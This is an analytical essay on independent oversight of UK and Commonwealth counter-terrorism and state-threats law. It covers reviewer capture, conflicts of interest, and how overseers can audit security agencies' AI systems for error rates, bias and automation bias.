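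Several gaps in terrorism law leave that case uncovered. A chatbot is not a person, so it cannot commit an offence or join a conspiracy. A user who urges it to support terrorism is not encouraging any human being. If the conversation stays private, nobody has published anything. And because the conversation is not a crime, whoever built the chatbot has not helped anyone commit one. Someone could therefore design a chatbot to radicalise isolated people and perhaps break no terrorism law, unless the chatbot gave practical help with an attack.

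Hall looked for a solution in the law on hacking tools, which punishes people who make or supply a tool for criminal use whether or not anyone has used it. He considered a terrorism version but doubted it would work. Terrorism law covers only a narrow range of propaganda, so prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce that kind. Broader wording might catch a satirist, or the developer of a general model who is virtually certain that a few of its millions of users will misuse it. He preferred a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

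The words "specifically designed" protect ordinary developers but limit what the offence could achieve. Hall expected propagandists to use powerful general models rather than build their own. He knew of no chatbot made for terrorist radicalisation, and acknowledged there was little evidence that a new law would solve an existing problem. He argued for acting early because lonely people, including children, might be especially vulnerable, and because a law would warn technology companies even if prosecutions were rare.

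Mahmood, the Home Secretary, replied five months after publication. Her *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025) accepted seven of Hall's ten recommendations, partly accepted two and rejected one. On AI, she agreed that terrorism law was difficult to apply to developers and promised to include his recommendation in the department's work on "wider AI legislative plans". Almost a year later, MPs were still pointing out that Britain had no law on the safety of advanced AI.

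Some of the acceptances committed the government to very little. Mahmood agreed to discuss humanitarian aid with the Chancellor and the Foreign Secretary, with whom she said she already worked closely. She agreed to start collecting figures on two new police powers, but not yet to publish them. The recommendation she rejected would have constrained the government more. Hall was worried that some people under terrorism restrictions could not get legal aid in time, and Mahmood refused to delay new restrictions until funding was in place.

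But a recommendation that seems to have failed may still be adopted later, when there is a suitable bill. In his report on 2021, Hall proposed a new court order to divert children from violence. By the time of Mahmood's reply, the government was creating such orders for people aged 21 and under in its Crime and Policing Bill, which also contained several of Hall's other earlier proposals.

### A new power against state-backed groups

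Hall's proposal on state threats moved much faster, probably because the government had asked for it. Anderson had noticed the same difference in his own work. Any politically feasible recommendation had a good chance of being adopted if ministers had chosen the subject, but his recommendations on subjects he chose himself often needed help from courts, committees or the press before the Home Office took them up.

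In December 2024 the Home Secretary asked Hall which terrorism powers the government could copy for use against hostile states. British ministers can proscribe a terrorist group, which makes belonging to it or supporting it a crime. They had proscribed the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, but not Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, because the Corps is part of a state. Hall thought proscribing a state body would stretch the meaning of terrorism and would not help against people who steal secrets or interfere in politics.

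In his *State Threat and Terrorism report* (May 2025), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation proposed a separate power to issue notices against foreign intelligence services, equivalent in effect to proscription, though he avoided calling it that. In a letter quoted in Jewish News' *Board’s acting president welcomes new government powers targeting IRGC*, the Home Office explained that international law does not let Britain ban the existence of a foreign state's organisation, although Britain can punish people who help one.

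The Home Office's factsheet *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), dated 9 June, said the new power reflected his recommendation. The bill became law on 8 July, less than fourteen months after his report. The Act goes further than notices against intelligence services because it lets the Home Secretary designate any "body" involved in hostile activity for a foreign power, such as a mercenary group or a sabotage network. Supporting or assisting a designated body can lead to 14 years in prison. The first designations took effect on 17 July and covered the Revolutionary Guard Corps and two other groups, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026).

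Parliament had about a month to examine the bill. The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) admitted that officials had not consulted outside groups on its details because of the pace, although ministers had had Hall's report for a year. The notes relied on his analysis to assess whether existing law was sufficient. A trusted reviewer can therefore help a government hurry a law through. The notes also said that the reviewer of state threats laws would monitor the new power, so Rupert Jones must now judge a power that his predecessor proposed.

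The lack of consultation meant that at least one problem was found only in Parliament. The bill made it a crime to accept a "material benefit" from a designated body, and counted information as a benefit. On 23 June Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, pointed out that such a body might tell an aid agency where landmines were. The explanatory notes stated that the government did not intend to criminalise humanitarian work, but the clause contained no suitable defence.

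Two days later Hall, the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, published his *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026). He thought a prosecution unlikely, but feared that the risk alone could unnerve charities' trustees and banks. He was wary of a general humanitarian defence because hostile states can use aid work as cover, so he drafted a narrow amendment to protect people who had a reasonable excuse for accepting information about activity outside the United Kingdom.

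Parliament passed a wider defence than the one he drafted. According to Baker McKenzie, it protects conduct for the purpose of carrying out humanitarian activities and is not confined to information. Aid organisations had also been lobbying. Their British network, Bond, had set out concerns about the bill that same month in a briefing, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026).

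## Judging whether a reviewer has grown too close to the agencies

Jonathan Hall's agreement with the Home Office helped a new state threats power pass through Parliament in about a month. There is no particular reason to doubt his judgement, but an outsider cannot tell from agreement alone whether a reviewer has weighed the secret evidence well or has come to think like the officials who supply it. An overseer is captured when it serves the interests, or shares the assumptions, of the body it oversees. This can happen even when a reviewer has full access and publishes on time. A reviewer may absorb the agencies' outlook, have a private interest in their work, end up settling disputes between ministers, or give an approval that discourages others from looking.

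### Colville and Rowe

In March 1994 the legal academic Conor Gearty published "The blinkered barrister" in the Guardian. As Anderson recounts, the article contrasted two reviewers of the terrorism laws. Viscount Colville, who reviewed them for 1986 to 1992, had shown a "nagging concern for civil liberties" and been a persistent nuisance to the government. Gearty found Colville's successor, John Rowe, uncritical. Rowe's first annual review covered 1993, so Gearty had very little published work to judge him on.

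Anderson answers the criticism by noting that Rowe kept defending the power to exclude people from parts of the United Kingdom after a new Home Secretary became inclined to drop it. Anderson saw integrity in this, and it does suggest that Rowe was not trying to please the minister. But a reviewer who had absorbed the police's outlook would probably have defended the power too. A reviewer can be independent of ministers without being independent of the agencies, so public disagreement with one proves little about independence from the other.

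### Lord Carlile's record

Most of the British argument about capture concerns Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011. His positions on the main powers, and what became of them, appear in Anderson's account and in two reports by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights from Carlile's last full year in office: *Counter–Terrorism Policy and Human Rights (Sixteenth Report)* (2010) and *Counter–Terrorism Policy and Human Rights (Seventeenth Report)* (2010).

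| Subject | Carlile's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite detention of foreign suspects who could not be deported | Qualified support | The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against it |
| Up to 90 days' detention before charge | Qualified support | Parliament voted it down |
| Stop and search without suspicion | The police were overusing it | The European Court of Human Rights ruled against it, and Parliament repealed it |
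| Control orders | Necessary, but with a two-year maximum | The government replaced them in 2011 and adopted the maximum |
| Bail for people arrested under the Terrorism Act | Ministers should consider it | The Home Secretary refused |
| Intercepted calls and messages as evidence in terrorism trials | In favour, then against by November 2009 | The government rejected its own proposed scheme a month later |

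Even on detention, he did not simply repeat the police's case. According to The Independent, he thought that a new offence of terrorist training, in the same 2005 package as the 90-day proposal, might be too broad and could criminalise undercover journalists. Two years later he called the row over the number of days "completely sterile" and wanted judges to decide how long the police could hold each suspect, according to a press report reproduced in LCCSA's *Let judges decide how long to detain suspects* (2007). That would have removed Parliament's fixed limit, but a judge would have made the final decision rather than a police officer.

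The better evidence that Carlile shared the agencies' outlook is that he declined to ask whether Britain needed special terrorism laws. Blackbourn, in *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties*, quotes his first report, in which he took that need as "a basic tenet, not open to question". His predecessor, Rowe, had expected the next reviewer to consider whether the country still needed the Terrorism Act. Blackbourn accepts that Carlile was within his official remit, which covered only how the laws operated, but she contrasts him with Anderson, who also asked whether powers were necessary, proportionate and fair.

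Carlile's critics often blamed the length of his service. In February 2010 Andrew Dismore, the Labour MP who chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, wondered whether Carlile's objectivity had "worn a little thin" after so many years with the same security officials. Another member asked whether any reviewer might "go native". The Guardian's *Lord Carlile's 'credibility' as terror watchdog questioned by MP* (2010) reports that Dismore also suggested that Carlile's term should end. Long service may have had some effect, but it cannot explain the tenet, which dates from 2002.

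Carlile's change of mind about intercepted communications fits the theory of gradual drift better, since the agencies had been resisting their use in court unless they kept control of the material. But new evidence may have convinced him. In May 2009 the government reported that an independent senior barrister had studied nine control order cases and found that intercepts would not have made prosecution possible in any of them.

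Carlile also reported every year that, having read the intelligence, he would have made the same decision as the Home Secretary in every control order case. By February 2010, 45 people had been under these orders. If an independent reader would disagree with one order in twenty, the chance of agreeing with all 45 would be 0.95^45, or about one in ten. If the reader would disagree with one in ten, the chance would be below one in a hundred. But the law required only reasonable grounds for suspicion, and officials had presumably dropped the weakest cases before the Home Secretary saw them. An honest reviewer might therefore disagree so rarely that agreeing in every case would be unsurprising.

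Carlile's strongest defence against the charge that he grew too close to the agencies is that he recommended the two-year maximum on restrictions. He had read the secret files, so he knew whom it might release. In early 2014, the limit freed two men from all restrictions, although the Home Secretary and the High Court believed they had been part of a plot to bring down several airliners. MI5 is very unlikely to have welcomed their release.

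In late November 2010, Lord Carlile proposed replacing control orders with a system that required more proof for the most serious restrictions and no longer forced suspects to move to another town. Worthington (2010) objected in *Lord Carlile, Discredited Advocate of Control Orders, Presents Flawed Alternative* that the scheme still depended on secret evidence and that Carlile's views had hardly changed. Anderson later recommended bringing back forced relocation.

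On this record, Carlile shared the agencies' basic assumption about special laws but disagreed with them on several matters they cared about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had often found his reports useful. It criticised the post itself, whose holder could serve for many years with a secretariat inside the Home Office. It wanted Parliament to appoint the reviewer for a single five-year term and to receive the reports directly. A shorter term would give a reviewer less time to absorb the agencies' outlook, but it would not exclude someone who already held it.

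### Outside interests in Canada

Canada's former Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC), which reviewed the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), lost two chairs in a row over their private business interests. As far as is known, neither also worked for CSIS, but their outside interests gave people reasons not to trust the committee.

Arthur Porter, a doctor who ran a large Montreal hospital group, joined SIRC in 2008 and became its chair in 2010. The National Post's *The Rise and Fall of Arthur Porter* (2014) drew on his memoir to argue that the appointment was pure patronage: he had friends in the governing Conservative party, went to its fundraisers and knew nothing about intelligence. He resigned in November 2011 after the newspaper revealed business dealings with a Montreal consultant and close ties to the president of Sierra Leone, according to Maclean's. He had wired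 the consultant $200,000 of his own money over an infrastructure deal in Africa, according to a National Post report reproduced by The Sierra Leone Telegraph. He had undisclosed foreign dealings while he was reading Canada's secrets and vouching for its spies. By 2014 he was in a Panamanian jail, fighting extradition on fraud charges over a hospital contract.

Chuck Strahl, a former Conservative minister, took over in 2012. Global News' *Former MP Chuck Strahl steps down as Canada’s spy watchdog* reports that he registered in December 2013 to lobby the government of British Columbia for Northern Gateway, Enbridge's proposed oil pipeline. The federal ethics commissioner found that he had broken no rules. She knew of no Enbridge matter before the committee, and he had planned to step aside if one came up. He called the criticism "entirely spurious and unfounded", but resigned in January 2014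 to avoid distracting from the committee's work.

The defence did not help people who might have wanted to complain to SIRC. The Tyee (2014) reported that the national energy regulator had asked CSIS and the federal police to investigate possible security threats from the pipeline's opponents. An opponent who suspected CSIS of spying would have had to complain to a committee whose chair was lobbying for the pipeline.

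Eight months later, SIRC chose Yves Fortier, a former director of another pipeline company, TransCanada, to investigate such a complaint. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association had alleged spying on environmental activists, and it asked Fortier to step aside (Darpan's *Canada's spy watchdog's past oil ties spark concerns* (2014)). The Vancouver Observer found a company document that listed him as owning 2,086 TransCanada shares in 1998. In a letter that the Council of Canadians quoted, the association acknowledged Fortier's record but wanted justice "not only done, but seen to be done".

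Stepping aside works only if a colleague with no such interest can take the case. SIRC then had three members instead of five, and the other two were a former Conservative MP and a private security specialist.

An outsider can detect a financial conflict of interest more easily than a shared outlook, because financial dealings tend to leave records. Strahl's lobbying was in a public register, and Fortier's shares were in a corporate filing. A reviewer could publish a list of clients, directorships, shareholdings and foreign business on appointment and update it every year. Such a list might have exposed Porter's dealings sooner, if he had filled it in honestly.

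The Canadian lawyer Clayton Ruby suggested that such watchdogs work full-time and hold no outside posts, or at least be banned from lobbying. British reviewers have defended outside work. Anderson thought an independent legal practice was the surest protection against the pressures of the job. Hall wrote in the barristers' magazine Counsel that arguing in court keeps reviewers humble and sceptical, and that private practice reminds them that they are outsiders.

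The two positions can be reconciled by considering who pays for the reviewer's other work. A barrister who earns a living defending the government in terrorism cases has much more to lose by annoying the Home Office than one with many private clients. A sensible rule would ban lobbying and any paid work for people or bodies with a stake in what the agencies do, including the government, and allow other outside work. Anderson followed part of this rule when he gave up the client whose assets the government had frozen.

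### A report in six days

On 11 September 2014 the prime minister, the deputy prime minister and the Home Secretary asked Anderson to settle a disagreement between the Conservative and Liberal Democrat halves of the government over whether to bring back the power to relocate suspects. Under control orders, the government had made 23 suspects move to towns up to two or three hours from home, and none had absconded while living there. The coalition abolished this power in 2011, when it replaced control orders with milder restrictions. Two suspects then disappeared, Labour exploited the escapes, and officials became reluctant to impose the new restrictions on anyone.

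Anderson delivered a highly classified report six days later. In that time he questioned the Home Office, MI5 and the Metropolitan Police, listened to regional police officers, and read internal reviews of the escapes. He also reread every High Court judgment on relocation, including the secret ones. He had the suspects' side from his notes of earlier meetings with them and their representatives.

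He concluded that banning a suspect from certain areas could not stop the suspect from meeting dangerous associates in his own neighbourhood, and that the government should restore relocation within legal limits. He also proposed changes that Liberal Democrats were likely to prefer, such as a higher standard of proof and a narrower definition of terrorism-related activity. The government said it accepted all ten recommendations, though it carried out one or two only in part. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had always opposed relocation but reluctantly accepted his judgement that the threat had changed.

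Anderson thought he had more influence here than anywhere except in *A Question of Trust*. That influence was also unusually hard to check. The Home Office refused to publish even a redacted version, so critics could not read the evidence for restoring one of the harshest powers available against people without a conviction. Anderson even negotiated the wording of the new definition in a private meeting with the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, which meant he helped draft a law he was also responsible for reviewing.

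When ministers commission a report like this, an outsider can look at who chose the question, how long the reviewer had, whom the reviewer had time to hear and whether the evidence was later published. The 2014 report does badly on all of these. An outsider can also check what the reviewer said before ministers asked. In March 2014 Anderson wrote publicly that the government should look again at where suspects could live, but restore relocation only if exclusion zones were not enough. In his secret report he answered the question he had set in public, which makes it less likely that he shaped his answer to suit a political deal. He also published an account of his recommendations the following March, though not the report itself.

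He defended such commissions by arguing that they give ministers better evidence for a decision they have to make anyway. This is reasonable, and a government that hopes for approval does not always get it. The Home Office no doubt hoped for his public support when it showed him its draft Counter-Extremism Bill, but he later said that no other document had alarmed him as much in his time as reviewer. Still, a reviewer asked to break a deadlock could agree only on condition that a version of the report is published, and ministers who need an answer within a week would find it hard to refuse.

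### When approval protects a power

A reviewer can be independent of everyone and still make a power harder to challenge. The clearest example is the 2011 case about police stops at ports, in which the judge relied on Lord Carlile's annual reports. The traveller was asking for permission to bring a challenge, so the judge had to decide only whether the case was arguable. The judge did not doubt that the man felt "wrongly and unfairly treated", but held that nobody could arguably claim the power was unnecessary, so the case never reached a full hearing.

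This ruling led Anderson to warn that review could act as a veil. Carlile had started by assuming that Britain needed special terrorism laws, and the judge then cited his reports as confirmation that one of those laws was necessary. Part of what the court treated as a finding may therefore have been an assumption. The question also proved to be arguable, since the European Court of Human Rights agreed in May 2013 to consider a challenge to the same power, and Britain's Supreme Court gave another traveller permission to appeal the following February.

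This problem becomes visible when judges, ministers or MPs cite the reviewer's approval where they would normally have to give their own reasons. Gareth Peirce, a solicitor who represented people under control orders, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Carlile gave the government's measures a "further veneer".

In a reviewer's defence, the same reports can help to end a power. The police used their power to stop and search people without suspicion more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power, it relied extensively on Carlile's reports, in which he had criticised how often the power was used unnecessarily. He could not control how either court used his work, and a reviewer who finds that a law works well ought to be able to say so.

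A reviewer can list what the review assumed and did not examine, so that its approval is less likely to be misused. Anderson did this in 2016, when he left Parliament to decide whether the bulk powers were proportionate, but Theresa May still presented his report as a reason to keep them. A reviewer may therefore also have to correct ministers in public.

### Telling agreement from capture

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the agencies is poor evidence of either independence or capture. If the agencies are usually right, an honest reviewer will usually agree with them. Officials who know that a reviewer will read the file may also drop their weaker proposals in advance, so a good reviewer could agree more often than a bad one. If critics judged reviewers by how often they disagreed, reviewers would have a reason to invent objections. Anderson mentioned the danger of a reviewer who had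 "gone rogue" alongside one who had gone native. An outsider therefore has to look for evidence that would differ between an honest reviewer and a captured one.

Findings against the agencies' interest are the most obvious evidence of independence, but some are stronger evidence than others. Carlile's complaint that the police overused their stop and search power is weaker evidence, because a friendly adviser could have given the same warning. Acting on it sooner might have saved the power from the European court. The two-year limit on control orders is better evidence, because it took away something the agencies wanted to keep. It helps to ask what an agency would have lost by following the advice, and whether the reviewer repeated it after a refusal.

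Courts sometimes check a reviewer's conclusions later, using documents the reviewer may not have seen. In the clearest British example, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2005 that MI5 respected human rights and that coercive interrogation was alien to the service's ethics. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal found that this was at odds with the evidence before the court. The error is a good reason to check the committee's other findings, though it does not show whether the committee was captured or misled. At the time, the committee's staff came from the Cabinet Office and its legal advice apparently came from the same source as the government's.

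The control order cases are a less useful check than they seem. Between September and December 2009 the government ended six orders, all of which Carlile had presumably endorsed. It ended three because it could not tell the suspects enough about the allegations to satisfy a new court ruling, two because it no longer thought them necessary, and one because a court ordered it to. Only the two that the government no longer thought necessary bear directly on whether the restrictions were needed, and circumstances may have changed since it imposed them.

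Carlile's view of the procedure was easier to test. He reported that it had worked reasonably well in 2009, and that better training and closer co-operation should resolve the concerns of the special advocates who represented suspects in secret hearings. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from three of these advocates that month and concluded that the system was no longer sustainable. Reviewers could make such checks easier by stating in each report what they expect the courts to decide and why.

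A published list of meetings would show whom a reviewer had listened to. Carlile wrote that he had received no complaints about the court procedures from people under control orders or their lawyers. Peirce had not complained to him, but she told the committee that people under the orders saw his assessments as an extension of the unfairness. A lack of complaints can therefore mean people have given up on the reviewer.

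The list could give the hours spent with each agency, with suspects, and with lawyers and campaigners, without naming anyone at risk. Readers would need to interpret these figures, because a reviewer has to spend long hours with officials to understand their work, even if those hours also soften the reviewer's views, as Anderson's time with port officers may have done.

What reviewers do after leaving office is also evidence, though it comes too late to protect the public from a bad report. In late 2012 Carlile formed an organisation with Sir John Scarlett, a former head of MI6, according to Powerbase's *Alex Carlile*, a page on a campaigning wiki. Carlile also supported an attempt in the House of Lords to widen surveillance powers, citing the views of the head of MI5 and London's police commissioner, according to a critical article on the party website Liberal Democrat Voice. Four months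 after leaving office, Anderson accepted a government commission to check how MI5 and the police had reviewed their own handling of intelligence before four terrorist attacks in 2017. He thought the work went well but was acutely aware that joining a process managed by others could damage his reputation. Former reviewers are better qualified for this kind of work than for most other jobs, so taking it is weak evidence of closeness unless it follows a run of favourable reports. The same caution applies to people who move between AI companies and government.

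In 2019, the government chose Carlile to review Prevent, its programme to stop people being drawn into terrorism. Liberty argued in its *Public statement on the appointment of Lord Carlile of Berriew as independent* (2019) that his close ties to the programme and public support for it undermined the review from the start, and that the government had broken its own code on appointments. In Liberty's *Appointment of ‘biased’ Prevent reviewer beggars belief* (2019), the group's director said Carlile had publicly admitted to being biased in Prevent's favour. Carlile replied that his decade as terrorism reviewer showed a "strong track record" of independence and promised to rely on evidence, according to The Independent's *Calls mount for Prevent counter-extremism reviewer to be sacked after branding own*.

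He did not finish the review. In September 2020 he told the House of Lords that he hoped his successor would receive the large body of evidence he had collected and reach an independent view (Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill Debate* (2020)). His mixed record as terrorism reviewer supported his reply, but he was a poor choice to judge Prevent because he had already taken a public position on it. Requiring former reviewers to wait two or three years before taking paid work from the government or the agencies would remove some of the temptation to please them. It would not have prevented this appointment, which came eight years after he left office.

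## Reviewing how security agencies use AI

Overseers in at least five countries have started to examine how security agencies use AI. The fullest published reviews, from Australia and New Zealand, found nothing unlawful. However, they don't give an error rate for any system, so readers cannot tell whether an AI tool works or how many innocent people it affects.

### What overseers have found

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security checks whether intelligence agencies act lawfully and properly, while the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor reviews the laws themselves. In January 2024 the Inspector-General, Christopher Jessup, opened an inquiry into how the six agencies he oversaw used AI, which he conducted through written questions. Jessup's *Preliminary Inquiry* (2024), finished that May, raised no concerns about legality or human rights. The agencies mainly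 used AI to help analysts make sense of large, messy collections of data, and none used it to make decisions or act automatically. A few wanted to explore more autonomous systems.

Jessup considered whether to open a fuller inquiry and decided against it. He relied largely on the agencies' own answers and mentioned no tests by his office. By the standard that Anderson applied to bulk powers, this is weak evidence that the systems worked properly, and it is now two and a half years old. In one of his three recommendations, Jessup encouraged the agencies to keep talking to policymakers so that new AI laws would not rule out their work. This suited the agencies very well, but he had a reason for it. People usually write AI rules for departments that deal openly with citizens, and such rules can fit covert work badly.

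Brendan Horsley, who holds the equivalent post in New Zealand, examined how the country's security service and its signals agency approve and run AI systems. His full report is secret. In the public summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), he found that both agencies had been cautious and that neither relied on AI outputs for decisions. He criticised their record-keeping because guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems and some paperwork described risks poorly. He also warned that vital information could become scattered as the number of tools grew.

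In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office were in the early stages of adopting AI. The FBI had an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of its AI uses. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was collecting public comments on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, and it lost its quorum six months later. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's submission to the board defined AI broadly enough to include simple automated processes that affect human decisions.

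Canada's NSIRA has begun a wider review. In October 2025 it told the prime minister and 12 other ministers that it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security work. In its letter announcing the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), NSIRA said it might inspect some technical systems itself. It listed the review as in progress in December 2025.

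Three months before that letter, NSIRA introduced a shorter kind of review that examines a single system or process, starting with one activity of the spy agency CSIS. According to NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS)* (2025), the review team would need "direct or directed access to technical systems". This presumably means reviewers either operate the system or tell an official what to do with it. Documents describe how a system is meant to behave, so a reviewer who sees nothing else cannot tell whether it does.

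In Britain, IPCO decided in 2024 which AI systems it would oversee. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*, they include tools that help officials apply for a surveillance power, analyse the data it produces, or manage what the agency keeps, shares and deletes. They also include AI features in ordinary office software. Inspectors now use these criteria, but the report's chapter on technology contains no findings about any particular system.

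IPCO gets technical help from the Technology Advisory Panel, which Anderson recommended in 2016. Computer Weekly described the panel as six experts, including academics and former spies. In 2024 members joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ and three police organisations, both to give advice and to learn how the work is done. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, the panel cannot bind the judges who approve warrants. Much of its advice is too sensitive to publish.

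The Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) is probably IPCO's most useful public work. It lists questions to ask about an AI model at each stage, from the first idea to the use of its results. The panel says the list is neither IPCO policy nor a legal test, but a reviewer in any country could use it.

### Britain's rules on data for training models

An agency needs data to build a model as well as to run it. Under the 2016 Investigatory Powers Act, a British agency that wanted to keep a bulk personal dataset needed a minister's warrant and a judge's approval, even if the dataset contained only published articles. Anderson reviewed the Act again in his *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) and endorsed changes that would make the agencies more agile while keeping strong independent scrutiny. He also expected that new technology, including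 AI, would require the Act to be replaced entirely for the 2030s.

Parliament amended the Act in 2024 and created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judge can now approve a category of such datasets, and the agency can then add others that fit the category without asking a judge each time. The more widely an agency draws a category, the more datasets it can add this way. Shortly before the rules took effect in October 2024, the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications, and IPCO had concerns about how they had defined the categories.

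The government said in its draft code of practice that the way a dataset is used might affect how private it is, and gave building and testing machine learning models as an example. IPCO agreed that the use was relevant, but did not accept that training a model necessarily pointed towards low privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, it "might actually suggest the contrary". For example, an agency could use the same million public posts to train a translation tool, which would reveal little about the people who wrote them, or a system that guesses a stranger's religion or politics.

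A reviewer should therefore ask what a model is for as well as what is in the dataset, and check later that the agency has not put the model to a more intrusive use. An agency may delete a dataset but keep a model trained on it, so the reviewer also needs to know what happens to the model when the permission for the data ends.

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain ministerial authorisations before CSIS or the signals agency CSE can act on them. In April 2024 he rejected part of an authorisation that would have let CSE do research to develop new capabilities. Lux Ex Umbra (2025), a blog, quotes his explanation that contradictions in the record left it unclear how CSE would treat information about Canadians. The decision was not specifically about AI, but an agency that trains a model on intercepted material would have to answer the same objection.

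### Finding the systems and their legal authority

A review would start with an inventory of every AI system the agency uses, is testing or has retired, listing each system's purpose, owner, data, supplier and current version. The FBI has an inventory, and New Zealand's agencies have asked an expert group to create one.

The reviewer then has to check that the inventory is complete. In October 2026 IPCO disclosed that GCHQ could not account for memory sticks, hard drives and other portable storage devices, and that GCHQ put the losses "in the thousands". *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that overseers had raised the underlying problems several years earlier. An agency that loses track of physical objects may well lose track of software, which staff can copy without anything going missing. The reviewer can compare the inventory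 with purchase records and computing bills, and ask analysts which tools they use on an ordinary day. AI features added in updates to software the agency already had are probably the easiest systems to miss.

For each system, the reviewer needs to find the legal authority both for the data that trained it and for using it on real people. New Zealand's intelligence law does not mention AI, so Horsley concluded that the legality of a system depends on what the agency does with it. An agency can test a tool on dummy data without authorisation, but it needs a warrant to use one in covert surveillance of a private place, and that warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI as such.

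This is sensible law, but it can hide a large increase in intrusion. A minister may sign a warrant on the assumption that analysts will read a small part of the material, and the agency may later buy software that processes all of it, without any change to the warrant's wording. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, argues that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps of this general kind. The group adds that British agencies can be exempt from some safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. Anderson, who is much friendlier to the agencies, also expected the Act to need replacing.

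### A 99% accurate system that is usually wrong

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. Its system catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The agency could truthfully call the system 99% accurate.

The system flags 99 of the 100 targets. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is therefore

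99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

Targets are so rare that even a small error rate among innocent people produces a hundred times as many false flags as correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

The system may still be useful. A flagged person has about one chance in 102 of being a target, compared with one in 10,000 for a person picked at random, so an analyst who starts with the flags will save a lot of work. But a flag alone would be a very poor reason to detain someone.

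An agency can miss this problem if it tests the system on unrealistic data. If developers test it on 1,000 known targets and 1,000 other people, the system will correctly flag 990 targets and wrongly flag 10 other people, so 99% of its flags will be right. Its error rates are the same as before, but the share of correct flags is high because half the people in the test are targets. The Technology Advisory Panel asks whether the data used in training, testing and operation match, which may be the most important technical question for a reviewer to ask.

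To discover that only 1% of flags are right, the reviewer needs records that many organisations do not keep.

| Record | What it would show in this example |
|---|---|
| Log of each screening run | 1,000,000 people screened, 10,098 flagged |
| Outcome of each flag | 99 confirmed as targets, 9,999 not |
| Description of the test data | Whether targets were as rare in the test as in real use |
| Log of actions taken | What officials did to the people wrongly flagged |
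| Targets the agency found by other means | The one target that the system missed |

The reviewer needs only the first two records to calculate the 1%. If the agency does not record outcomes, the reviewer can pick 500 flags at random and have investigators check each one. About five should be right.

Missed targets are much harder to count. A random sample of the 989,902 people whom the system did not flag will almost certainly not include the one target among them. The reviewer has to look at targets who were discovered in other ways, or add known cases to the data and see whether the system catches them. Even a good result is uncertain when the test includes few targets. A system that catches 99 of 100 known targets could plausibly have a true catch rate of only about 95%.

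Errors can also fall more heavily on one group without this showing in the overall error rate. If half of the 9,999 false flags fell on a minority of 50,000 people, the system would wrongly flag one in ten of them, compared with about one in 190 of everyone else. The reviewer therefore needs the flags broken down by group, which may require the agency to hold sensitive information about ethnicity or religion that it would otherwise have no reason to keep.

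Counting how often an agency uses a tool or dataset can also help reviewers judge its value. In 2025, CSIS applied to keep a foreign dataset that it had held for five years. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner approved the renewal but pointed out that CSIS's rare searches of the dataset undermined its claim that the data would help, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). A reviewer could likewise question an agency's claim that an AI tool is useful if nobody follows up on the tool's flags.

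### Who acts on a flag

Agencies commonly answer worries about errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which Jessup and Horsley both found reassuring. How well this check works depends on the time and information the person has. At half an hour each, 10,098 flags would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three analysts working for a year. If, according to the logs, one analyst cleared them all in a month, that analyst spent less than a minute on each, on average.

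Jessup warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and stop exercising one's own judgement. A reviewer can look for it by checking how often analysts reject a flag, and whether they reject fewer over time. The reviewer can also insert flags known to be wrong and count how many the analysts catch. People who check flags also make mistakes, and the Technology Advisory Panel's *Factors of Proportionality Aide Memoire* lists error thresholds for human inspection as well as for machines.

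Officials may also be unable to explain why an AI system flagged someone. A port officer can usually give a reason for stopping a traveller, even if a bad one, but an analyst may know only that the system gave someone a high score. The engineers who built the system may not know much more. Jessup thought this made bias harder to deal with, because people generally understand human bias and can adjust for it.

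A reviewer can test software that scores travellers by running the same traveller's details through it many times under different surnames. If the score changes with the surname, the reviewer has evidence of bias that would be almost impossible to get about a port officer, who can't be tested this way. The test works only if the agency has kept the inputs and the version of the system that produced the flag. It also shows only which details affect the score, and these may not be good reasons to suspect anyone. The reviewer should therefore check that officials had separate grounds for suspicion before they took serious action against a person.

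### Updates and suppliers

A reviewer can report on a legal power once a year without missing much, because only Parliament or a court can change it. But an engineer can change an AI system in an afternoon, without approval from a minister or judge. For example, lowering the score needed for a flag might raise the rate of false flags from 1% to 2%. Among 999,900 people who should not be flagged, the system would then wrongly flag 19,998 instead of 9,999.

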